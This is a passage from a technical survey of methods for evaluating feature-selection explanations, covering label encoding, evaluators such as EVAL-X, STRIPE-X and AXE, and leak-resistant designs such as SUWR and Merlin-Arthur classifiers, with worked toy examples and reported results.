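| 100 | 92.4% | 91.0% |

The comparison figure is the classifier's 92.5%, except for the evaluator-copy scheme with one word, where voting changed some predictions and lowered the figure to 89.0%.

The conclusions that these schemes encode and that EVAL-X misses them both depend on Hsia and colleagues' own criteria. They count any explanation built from the predicted label alone as encoding, and they count EVAL-X as detecting it if accuracy or AUROC falls by more than 10 percentage points. The drop exceeds this limit for the word-ratio scheme with one and five words but not with ten or more, and for the evaluator-copy scheme only with ten. With fifty words, the evaluator-copy scheme's drop is half a point below the limit,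 which is about one review if the test set had some 200 reviews, as the rounding of the percentages suggests.

The 10-point limit is arbitrary, and the 2021 results of Jethani and colleagues suggest that an explainer can encode labels without a large drop in accuracy. On their synthetic data, L2X, INVASE and BASE-X often left out the control-flow feature, but none lost more than 4.5 points of accuracy under EVAL-X.

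### How much of the score is earned

Hsia and colleagues argue that a benchmark is useful only if efforts to raise its score lead to real improvements, as they did for image classification on ImageNet. A word list built from the predicted label scores almost as well as the complete review, even though it is not a better explanation. They do not rule out a better measure, noting that several definitions of privacy failed before differential privacy succeeded.

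Puli and colleagues classify such explanations as prediction-based encoding, and they introduced weak detection to study this kind of gaming. Their theorem about EVAL-X applies to log-likelihood with no limit on the explanation's size, but Hsia and colleagues limited the number of words and measured accuracy and AUROC. So their results don't contradict the theorem, and the theorem doesn't rule out gaming of the scores they tested. Their choice of metrics was fair because Jethani and colleagues had reported the same two.

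The displayed words do predict sentiment, so some of the score is deserved. A small example shows how one could measure the undeserved part. Suppose good and bad reviews are equally common, and each review contains three independent clues, each pointing to the true label with probability 0.7. The classifier predicts the label that most of the clues favor. An explanation may show two clues, and an ideal EVAL-X scores it.

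| Clues shown | Accuracy | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 78.4% | −0.482 |
| two that favor the predicted label | 78.4% | −0.535 |
| always the same two | 70.0% | −0.541 |

The label-guided choice is as accurate as the full set of clues, because two clues that favor the predicted label always make that label more likely than the other. It beats guessing by 28.4 points. An explainer that shows the same two clues every time beats guessing by 20 points, and the other 8.4 come from choosing the clues based on the predicted label.

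Scoring by log-likelihood removes nearly all of this advantage. Given two clues for a label and none against it, EVAL-X assigns that label a probability of 0.845. The label is correct only 78.4% of the time, because the explainer has hidden any clue against it. This overconfidence lowers the log-likelihood by almost as much as the better choice of clues raises it.

The advantage doesn't always disappear, though. In the three-bit example, where the label usually copies a if c = 1 and b if c = 0, both schemes Hsia and colleagues tested would show whichever of a and b equals the predicted label. Doing so scores −0.441, the same as the marginal encoder, while always showing a scores −0.611.

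The published figures are not enough to make this division for the film reviews, because Hsia and colleagues did not report log-likelihoods or the accuracy of a control that picks the most telling words for either label without consulting the prediction. Their results are strong evidence against ranking explainers by EVAL-X accuracy, but weaker evidence against EVAL-X with log-likelihood, which they did not test.

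### Explanations smaller than any training mask

The film reviews also show how unreliable a trained evaluator can be on short explanations. Hsia and colleagues scored the word-ratio scheme with five evaluators that differed only in their random seeds. Exact evaluators would all have given the same accuracy, but the accuracies from these five varied by about 6.4 points for explanations of one word, 5.4 for ten words, 1.2 for fifty and 0.2 for a hundred.

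Training on coin-flip masks is a likely reason. For the handwritten digits, 500 passes over the 60,000 training images would use 30 million masks. These would keep an average of 392 of the 784 pixels, with a standard deviation of 14, and even the smallest would keep about 315. EVAL-X's output for a one-pixel explanation is therefore pure extrapolation.

EVAL-X scored 11.4% on the one-pixel explanations from L2X. The most common digit in the MNIST test set, 1, accounts for 11.35% of the images, so the network may have output the same digit for nearly every image. An ideal evaluator could do little better with one background pixel, so the finding that L2X encodes labels still stands. A low score for a 50-pixel explanation would be harder to interpret, because the pixels might contain little information or the network might never have learned to predict from so few.

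### Other ways to draw the masks

The theory of EVAL-X doesn't require masks to keep each feature with probability 1/2, so an evaluator can draw its masks in other ways that cover small subsets better. The table compares four methods for a 784-pixel image.

| How the evaluator draws a mask | Masks that keep 1 pixel | Masks that keep 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| keep each pixel with probability 0.5 | practically never | practically never |
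| keep each pixel with probability 1/784 | 37% | practically never |
| draw the number of pixels evenly from 0 to 784, then draw the pixels | 1 in 785 | 1 in 785 |
| draw subsets with the weights that SHAP uses | 1 in 14 | about 1 in 680 |

Drawing the subset size first covers every size, which suits an evaluator that must score explanations of many sizes, but it doesn't cover every shape. An image has about 10^79 subsets of 50 pixels, and a random one looks like scattered dots, whereas an explainer may select a continuous stroke.

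The STRIPE-X procedure of Puli and colleagues trains the evaluator on the mask shapes the explainer produces by applying the explainer's masks to unrelated inputs. One version draws each distinct mask equally often, which gives rare masks more training. The other draws each mask in proportion to how often the explainer uses it, which concentrates training on the masks that count most in the final score.

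For the marginal encoder in the three-bit example, this raises the frequency of the masked input "a = 1, the rest hidden" from one draw in 16 to one in four. The increase would be far larger for an explainer that selects a few of many pixels. But since each explainer then has its own evaluator, a small difference between two explainers' scores may come from the evaluators rather than the explanations.

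### A check against 2,048 separate models

Jethani and colleagues tested how much accuracy EVAL-X loses by using a single network for all feature subsets. For each of their eleven-feature synthetic datasets, they trained a separate model on every subset, then scored the same explanations with EVAL-X and with these models. The table shows how far the AUROC from EVAL-X fell below that from the separate models.

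| Explainer | Gap on dataset 1 | Gap on dataset 2 | Gap on dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| L2X | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| INVASE | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| BASE-X | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

EVAL-X underestimated every AUROC, but never by more than 0.027. The explainers' ranking barely changed, and REAL-X was always first. On the first dataset, L2X scored slightly higher than INVASE under EVAL-X (0.742 against 0.740) but lower under the separate models (0.759 against 0.767), so a difference of a few thousandths in EVAL-X's AUROC is not enough to rank one explainer above another.

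The check is reassuring for small inputs, where mask coverage is not a problem. Over 1,000 passes through 10,000 examples, each of the 2,048 masks would appear nearly 5,000 times. AUROC also depends only on the order of the predictions, so a network could pass this check with probabilities that are uniformly too extreme or too cautious, and its log-likelihoods would be wrong.

### Small errors that pay

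An explainer optimized to exploit an evaluator's errors can raise its score by far more than the average size of those errors suggests. Puli and colleagues construct a case with two fair bits and two noise measurements. The label is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match (the XOR function). The noise measurements are unrelated to everything else.

Suppose a faulty evaluator assigns probability 1 to label 1 whenever it receives only the first noise measurement, and probability 1 to label 0 whenever it receives only the second. An explainer can compute the label from the two bits, then select the noise measurement that makes the evaluator predict that label. Its explanations contain only noise but score 0, the highest possible score. A correct evaluator would assign each label a probability of 0.5, so the same explanations would score −0.693.

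Training would quickly correct such an extreme error if those masks came up, so a milder error is more plausible. If the evaluator gives a probability of 0.6 where the true probability is 0.5, its expected loss under random masks rises by 0.020 nats on the affected inputs. The explainer picks whichever measurement has an error that raises its score, so it gains log 0.6 − log 0.5 = 0.182 nats, nine times as much. An error half as large adds only 0.005 nats to the loss but still gives the explainer 0.095. An evaluator can therefore appear well trained on random masks and still have errors that an explainer can exploit for a much larger gain.

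STRIPE-X's penalty gives some protection even with the faulty EVAL-X network, provided that the separate network that predicts the selections is accurate. The choice between the two noise measurements reveals the label completely, so the ENCODE-METER is 0.693 nats, and the penalty lowers the score to about −13.9 at α = 20.

### Retinal images that score better with parts missing

Estimation error also appears in real data. In the 2023 tests by Jethani and colleagues, FastSHAP-KL had no access to the true label, yet its top features scored slightly higher than the complete retinal image. The difference gives a rough lower limit on the evaluator's error.

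Jethani and colleagues suggest that the network may learn small subsets more easily than large ones, and note that it has exponentially many subsets to learn. In their comparison on complete images, the evaluator did slightly better than the original classifier (AUROC 0.951 against 0.947). As in the synthetic check, the evaluator's probabilities could be wrong without lowering its AUROC.

The choice of test images may also have contributed, though Jethani and colleagues do not discuss this. In the full dataset, 73.5% of the photographs are normal and only 2% show the most severe disease. The test set contained all five grades in equal numbers, so a network with perfect probabilities for the full dataset would be wrong for the test set. With every pixel hidden, for example, it would output each grade's share of the full dataset and score −2.49, while giving each grade 20% would score −1.61.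 Predictions for complete images could have the same bias towards "normal", and an explanation that left out signs of a healthy eye could then score higher without encoding anything.

This part of the error is easy to correct by multiplying each grade's probability by the grade's share of the test set, dividing by its share of the training set, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, the correction is exact if the network's original probabilities were right and the images within each grade are typical.

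### Calibration and separate predictors

Puli and colleagues suggest using better uncertainty estimates, including calibration, to address estimation error. A network is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. They also suggest conformal inference, which outputs a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, and training methods that make a network rely less on misleading shortcuts in the data. They did not test any of these with EVAL-X or STRIPE-X.

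The evaluator has to be accurate for each mask that the explainer uses, not just calibrated across all random masks together. A network might predict 0.6 for two masks when the true rates are 0.5 and 0.7. The errors cancel on average, but an explainer can still choose between the masks.

Recalibrating EVAL-X on the explainer's own explanations would make it reward label encoding again. When the marginal encoder shows a = 1, the label is 1 in 90% of cases, but EVAL-X assigns this label a probability of 0.7. Calibrating on only these cases would raise that estimate to 0.9, and the encoder's score would rise from −0.441 to −0.325, the maximum. A safe procedure applies each mask to inputs drawn without regard to the explainer's choice, for which 0.7 is correct.

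If an explainer uses only a few masks, an evaluator can also train a separate predictor for each one on all the inputs. An explainer that encodes each of ten digits as a single pixel would require about ten small models. Each model then has to predict from only one subset of features, whereas a shared network has to handle an enormous number of subsets. This becomes impractical when nearly every input has its own mask, unless the predictors need no training.

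### AXE and nearest neighbors

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose an evaluator of this kind, called AXE, for data in tables. It explains a model's outputs, not the original labels, and scores each explanation in four steps:

1. Take the n features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Reduce every example in the dataset to those n features.
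3. Find the k examples closest to the one being explained.
4. Predict the model's output from the outputs for these neighbors, and check whether the prediction is right.

The final score is the share of correct predictions. AXE never runs the model on altered inputs, so a model can't game the score by responding differently to them. Hsia and colleagues had gamed another popular score, comprehensiveness, in this way. Comprehensiveness measures how far a model's confidence falls after the evaluator deletes the explanation's words. They wrapped a film-review classifier in a program that detected reviews with words deleted and reported almost no confidence for them. The score for one explainer rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the classifier's performance on complete reviews did not change. With the wrapper, randomly chosen words scored 0.65, more than the 0.38 that LIME's words scored without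 it. The method would not work on EVAL-X either, because EVAL-X predicts from partial inputs with its own network.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models that base their decisions on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, but behave differently on artificial inputs to fool LIME or SHAP. They compared explanations that name the protected attribute with explanations that name a harmless decoy. For all ten models, AXE gave higher scores to those naming the protected attribute (0.955 to 1.000) than to those naming the decoy (0.680 to 0.765). Two scores that perturb the inputs failed for three and seven of the models. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) present the same 100% success rate as a reason to use AXE for choosing among models that make similar predictions in different ways.

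None of these tests involved encoding, because every explanation in a group named the same feature, and an explainer that always shows the same feature cannot encode. AXE's design blocks simple position codes because AXE looks for neighbors in the whole dataset. If an explainer shows a patient's height to signal pneumonia, the neighbors are patients of similar height with various diagnoses.

Marginal encoding still passes the evaluator. Suppose a classifier for the three-bit example always outputs the more likely label, and every input with the same displayed values counts as a neighbor.

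| Selector | Encodes? | AXE score |
|---|---|---|
| a and c if c = 1, b and c if c = 0 | no | 100% |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | yes | 100% |
| a if the output is 1, b if it is 0 | yes | 75% |
| always a | no | 75% |
| always c | no | 50% |

The marginal encoder reaches the maximum, so AXE fails even weak detection. The cause is the same as for EVAL-X with accuracy. Three quarters of the inputs with a = 1 have an output of 1, and the majority vote gives the correct answer even though this evidence is uncertain.

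Small neighborhoods also let an explainer game the evaluator, much as in the XOR example. The neighbors of an input along a pure-noise feature are in effect a random sample. If the two outputs are equally common and k is odd, their majority vote is right half of the time. An explainer that can look up these votes needs only one noise feature whose majority vote happens to be correct. With five independent noise features, at least one will be correct for 97% of inputs, so the explainer scores 97% without showing anything relevant. The published algorithm also doesn't exclude the explained example from its own neighbors. If the example is included, k = 1 gives every explanation a perfect score whenever all the examples have different feature values.

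Using more neighbors doesn't help as long as AXE counts only correct votes, because a 51% majority decides a vote just as a 90% majority does. An evaluator could instead treat the share of neighbors with each output as a probability and score its log-likelihood. With 1,000 neighbors, that share would typically differ from 50% by only one or two points for a noise feature, so choosing the luckiest of five noise features would gain a few hundredths of a nat. The marginal encoder's score would also fall below the maximum, since only 75% of its neighbors have the right output. But in a small dataset, the nearest 1,000 examples may not be similar to the one being explained, which would make the estimates for informative features less exact.

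## Restricting the explainer or adding an opponent

EVAL-X and STRIPE-X score explanations that an explainer has already produced. Other designs change the explainer or its training. Some restrict the input to the selector or the predictor, while others train an adversarial selector that exploits any code the predictor has learned.

### Revealing features one at a time

A selector cannot encode information that it never receives. Oosterhuis and colleagues build on this in a method called sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR). It begins with every feature hidden and repeats two steps:

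1. The selector receives the features revealed so far and decides, with some probability, whether to stop.
2. If it continues, it chooses more features to reveal, again using only the ones already revealed.

Revealed features always stay in the explanation. When the selector stops, the predictor guesses the label from them.

The proof that SUWR cannot leak follows the steps. Each decision depends only on features revealed by then, and all of these end up in the final explanation. The probability of reaching a mask v, added up over every order of revealing, therefore depends only on the values in v:

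P(E_v = 1 | x, y) = g(x_v)

This meets Oosterhuis and colleagues' condition for avoiding both label leakage and feature leakage. The guarantee holds for any network and training method because it comes from the order in which the selector receives information.

Oosterhuis and colleagues point out that a seemingly simpler design would break the guarantee. That design would score each mask from the values the mask displays, then divide by the sum of all the scores to get probabilities, but the sum also depends on features that the chosen mask hides.

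In the three-bit example, the label usually copies a if c = 1 and b if c = 0. The selector must choose the first bit to reveal without seeing any of the bits. To use c to choose between a and b, it must therefore reveal c first, and it cannot hide c afterwards. This rules out the marginal encoder, which uses c to choose between a and b but reveals only the chosen bit.

| Order of revealing | Average number of bits | Log-likelihood | Objective with a penalty of 0.05 per bit |
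|---|---|---|---|
| c, then the bit it points to | 2 | −0.325 | −0.425 |
| a, then c, then b if c = 0 | 2.5 | −0.325 | −0.450 |
| a, then b, then c if a and b differ | 2.5 | −0.325 | −0.450 |
| a only | 1 | −0.611 | −0.661 |

Three of these orders reach the maximum log-likelihood, but starting with c takes the fewest bits. Oosterhuis and colleagues found that, on their synthetic data, SUWR consistently learned to reveal the control-flow feature first.

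The drawback is a longer explanation or a lower score. With exactly one bit, SUWR can score at most −0.611, while the marginal encoder gets −0.441 from EVAL-X. If only the average length has to be one bit, SUWR can reach −0.509 by flipping its own coin to decide whether to show c with its bit or nothing.

SUWR can also need more features than leak-free selection requires. Suppose that exactly one of three features equals 1, and that the label depends on which one. A selector could show only the feature that equals 1 without leaking, since a 1 already implies that the other two are 0. SUWR has to search for the 1, and any 0 it reveals first stays in the explanation, so it needs 1.67 features on average. Columns that encode mutually exclusive categories have this structure. Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that SUWR can reproduce every leak-free selector when all combinations of feature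 values are possible, but they found a full solution only for very small problems with two binary features.

### SUWR compared with other explainers

Oosterhuis and colleagues tested SUWR on three synthetic datasets with a control-flow feature, using separate training and test data. The table gives selection results for the first dataset and the range of AUROC over all three, measured with each method's own predictor. TabNet is a network that selects features in several internal steps. The oracle is given the relevant features.

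| Method | How often it kept the control-flow feature | Share of relevant features it kept | Share of kept features that were irrelevant | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUWR | 100% | 98.0% | 20.0% | 0.810–0.896 |
| REAL-X | 100% | 99.9% | 41.9% | 0.748–0.842 |
| TabNet | 99.7% | 91.5% | 29.5% | 0.789–0.870 |
| INVASE | 56% | 91% | 10.2% | 0.780–0.877 |
| L2X | 56.5% | 79.2% | 34.7% | 0.781–0.876 |
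| Oracle | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.818–0.902 |

SUWR came close to the oracle and had the highest AUROC of the learned methods on every dataset. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leaking gives a selector more ways to overfit. But part of SUWR's lead over REAL-X may come from tuning, because REAL-X had higher AUROCs and kept far fewer irrelevant features when Jethani and colleagues tested it on the same kind of data in 2021.

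SUWR also beat REAL-X on images of handwritten digits and of clothing. On the clothing images, it did better with six nine-pixel patches than a method that shows the same ten patches of every image. On the digits, its advantage over a fixed set of pixels was marginal above thirty pixels.

The order in which the selector reveals patches can itself be informative. For one digit, the first three patches left only 3 and 8 as likely answers, and revealing a blank fourth patch made the prediction 3. When Oosterhuis and colleagues filled that patch with gray, the prediction changed to 8. However, every step requires another run of the selector, so large inputs need either many steps or coarse patches.

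SUWR is a way to build an explainer, so it cannot score one that someone else has trained, but its underlying rule provides a test. An explainer leaks if two inputs agree on all the values that a mask displays but have different probabilities of receiving that mask. The marginal encoder, for example, shows a for the input (1, 0, 1) and b for (1, 0, 0), even though a = 1 in both. An auditor could look for such pairs by changing the hidden features and rerunning the explainer, without any model of the label. A single pair proves leakage under Oosterhuis and colleagues' strict definition, which includes harmless dependence on noise. Proving that an explainer does not leak would require ruling out every such pair.

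### Filling the gaps with random values

Hide&Seek, the 2026 explainer by Ellinson and colleagues, lets the selector see everything but makes the mask hard for the predictor to detect. The selector gives each feature a weight m between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

m × (real value) + (1 − m) × (value drawn at random from the data).

Gradients can pass through this mixture, so the selector and the predictor can train together quickly. Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if every m is exactly 0 or 1 and the random values are drawn to fit the displayed ones. In practice, they use fractional weights and draw each feature independently, but they saw no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features.

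Fractional weights can be a weakness when features take only a few values. If a bit has a weight of 0.01, the mixture is 0.01 or 1 when the real bit is 1, and 0 or 0.99 when it is 0. A predictor that learned these four values could recover the bit exactly, even though the selector had marked it as almost irrelevant.

Even under the ideal conditions, hiding the mask does not prevent encoding as Puli and colleagues define it. Suppose a selector for the three-bit example shows a when a matches the likelier label, and b otherwise. Coin flips replace the other two bits, so the predictor cannot tell which bit is real. But the real bit always matches the likelier label. If the predictor sees a 1 for both a and b, the likelier label must be 1, and if it sees a 1 for a and a 0 for b, the likelier label is 1 with probability 0.75. The log-likelihood is −0.468. With a penalty between 0.143 and 0.225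 per bit, this encoder scores better than both showing c with its bit and showing nothing.

### Adding a hostile selector

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses three models whose names come from the theory of interactive proofs. Arthur is a classifier that receives only selected features and can output "don't know". Merlin selects features that lead Arthur to output the correct class, and Morgana selects features that lead it to output a wrong one. Arthur's input does not include which of the two made the selection.

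Their example is a set of pictures of boats and islands, in which sea and sky are equally common in both classes. Merlin could show the sea for boats and the sky for islands, and Arthur could learn this code. But Morgana could then show the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur would answer "island". To avoid such errors, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to show the boat or the island itself.

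Two error rates describe how well this works:

- **Completeness** is at least 1 − ε_c if, in each class, Arthur answers correctly on at least that share of Merlin's selections.
- **Soundness** is at least 1 − ε_s if, in each class, Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class on at most a share ε_s of inputs.

Both can be measured on test data. Wäldchen and colleagues use them to bound Merlin's average precision. To find the precision of one explanation, take all inputs that contain the displayed values and calculate the share that belong to the same class as the explained input. This includes inputs for which Merlin would have chosen other features, so precision depends on P(y | x_v), the distribution that EVAL-X estimates. The bound is

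precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

where B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, and κ and α describe the data and Morgana's strength. The displayed features then carry, on average, at least H(y) − h(precision) nats of information about the label, where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p.

If both error rates are 5%, the classes are equally common and κ/α = 1, the precision is at least 0.90 and the features carry at least 0.368 of the 0.693 nats. With κ/α = 6, these minimums drop to 0.71 and 0.09 nats. With κ/α = 20, the precision bound is 0.44, which is worse than chance and therefore useless.

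### What the bound assumes

The theory covers two classes and assumes that the input fully determines the class, so it applies to the three-bit example only if the label is never flipped.

The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, measures how much features that are spread across many inputs in one class are crowded into a few inputs in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with 14 images, for which κ is 6. Class A has six images that each show a different fish, plus one that shows six different fruits. Class B has six images that each show a different one of those fruits, plus one that shows all six fish. Merlin can show a fish for class A and a fruit for class B. This works for 12 of the 14 images, and Morgana can fool Arthur only on the two crowded ones. Yet each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so the precision is only 0.5.

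The number α is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's on inputs that contain features Merlin has used successfully. If Morgana is a weak optimizer, Arthur may appear sound only because Morgana has failed to find the misleading features. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that α should be reasonably large if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's. They cannot confirm that κ is small for a given dataset, but they conjecture that features exploiting a large κ are computationally hard to find.

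The next table applies the bound to the three-bit example without label noise. It assumes a perfect Morgana limited to as many bits as Merlin, so α = 1. For one-bit explanations, κ is 2. Arthur answers "don't know" to any selection his rule does not cover.

| Merlin's selection | Encodes? | Arthur's rule | ε_c | ε_s | Guaranteed precision | Actual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and the bit it points to | no | answer with that bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
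| only the bit that c points to | yes | answer with the displayed bit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| a if the label is 1, b if it is 0 | yes | 1 for a, 0 for b | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| always a | no | answer with a | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Morgana can fool Arthur by hiding c whenever a and b differ, so soundness exposes the marginal encoder despite its perfect completeness. But the constant explainer, which does not encode, gets a weaker guarantee than the marginal encoder. As with EVAL-X, only a result at the maximum rules out encoding. If the precision is 1, the displayed values already determine the label, so the selection can't add any information about it.

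### Tests, costs and outside audits

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether Merlin could conceal discrimination. Using census data, they trained the system to accept only men, limited Merlin to one feature and penalized it for showing a person's sex. Without a soundness requirement, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur learned to infer sex from which feature was shown. When they required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin showed the sex feature despite the penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin hide the feature, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance. They had removed marital status and relationship from the data because both correlate strongly with sex. With those features included, Merlin could reveal a person's sex through the feature values, and no check on the selection would prevent this.

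They also compared the bound with precision estimated from pairs of handwritten digits. The bound was always below the estimate. It was close for large masks but fell sharply for small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop recognising one of the two classes. Short explanations can therefore reduce accuracy and weaken the guarantee. Wäldchen and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary classifiers may be easier to train and more accurate.

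Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that a regulator could audit a company's hiring classifier with its own Morgana, provided that this Morgana is as powerful as the company's Merlin. If an explainer comes without an Arthur, an auditor could in principle freeze the explainer and train a new Arthur and Morgana around it, because one of their theorems holds for any fixed Merlin. If the best Arthur fails on a share ε of inputs against a perfect Morgana, Merlin's features fully determine the class on some subset containing at least 1 − ε of the data. The fish and fruit images show why this does not extend to the whole dataset. A perfect Morgana has to search every permitted selection, which is feasible for small tables, since there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of 14 features.

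In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) extend the method to larger images and many classes. A separate, frozen model first converts each image into concept scores, and Merlin and Morgana select from these scores instead of from pixels. Turan and colleagues report better accuracy than the pixel version on complex images. They state the bound separately for each class but acknowledge that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data, so they treat the theory as motivation and do not measure the bound in their experiments. The bound also covers only the concept scores, and a score computed from the whole image may contain information from anywhere in it.

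Whether an opponent prevents label encoding depends on its role. In an earlier design, a second classifier receives the features that the selector left out, and training rewards the selector when this classifier fails. Wäldchen and colleagues construct four film reviews in which the selector includes the word "The" to signal that "good" or "bad" should be reversed. The first classifier is always right and the second does no better than chance, although each selected phrase appears once in each class. The marginal encoder would also pass this test, as it does under ROAR.

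### Attacking a text classifier

Text researchers call the selected words a rationale, and many of their systems train the selector and predictor together. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* how such a selector can create a correlation that is absent from the data. In one example, similar to the punctuation code of Hsia and colleagues, a displayed full stop comes to mean a positive beer review, although full stops are equally common in negative ones.

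Their first experiment trained a selector only to keep about 10% of each text, without rewarding accurate predictions. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little evidence of sentiment. But the predictor trained on fragments did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorized accidental patterns in the training set rather than learned a code that also works on new data.

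A stronger test uses a third network, the attacker, which selects words from each review that make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can show it a full stop from a negative review. But if the predictor relies on real praise, the attacker has to find praise in a negative review, which is often impossible. Liu and colleagues train the predictor to give every class the same probability when it receives the attacker's selections. Training alternates between the attacker and the other two networks.

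Before this correction, the attacker succeeded often on all three sets of beer reviews. Afterwards, it succeeded about half the time, which Liu and colleagues interpret as random guessing. They also used F1 to measure how well the selected words matched those marked by human annotators. Across nine combinations of beer dataset and explanation length, the correction raised F1 by 0.9 to 9.0 points, and accuracy never fell. When they added it to a stronger existing method, F1 rose in all nine cases, but accuracy fell by about one point in two of them. Each text result comes from a single random seed. Like the radiologists' ranking of X-ray explanations, agreement with annotators does not rule out encoding.

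The theoretical argument assumes an attacker that can make any selection, so it gives no guarantee for a trained one. Even with an ideal attacker, the correction does not fully remove a code. Liu and colleagues calculate that a predictor will still assign real praise at least a 0.75 probability of being positive, even if the attacker sometimes finds praise in negative reviews. But the same calculation gives 0.75 for a full stop that occurs in every review, when the correct probability is 0.5. The code's score does fall from 0 to −0.288 nats, so a selector that can find real evidence may score higher by using it instead.

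The attacker also only partly corrects the marginal encoder. In the three-bit example without label noise, a predictor trained on the encoder's selections assigns label 1 a probability of 1 when given a = 1. Adding the attacker lowers this to 0.83, still above the true 0.75. The selector can restore the full score by also showing c, and it will do so if the penalty per bit is below about 0.18 nats.

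Anyone can train an attacker against an existing explainer that comes with its own predictor. A high success rate shows that the predictor accepts misleading selections, but not necessarily that the explainer encodes the label. For example, an explainer that always shows the bit *a* encodes nothing, but *a* is misleading for a quarter of the inputs, and an attacker can fool the predictor on these by showing the same bit.
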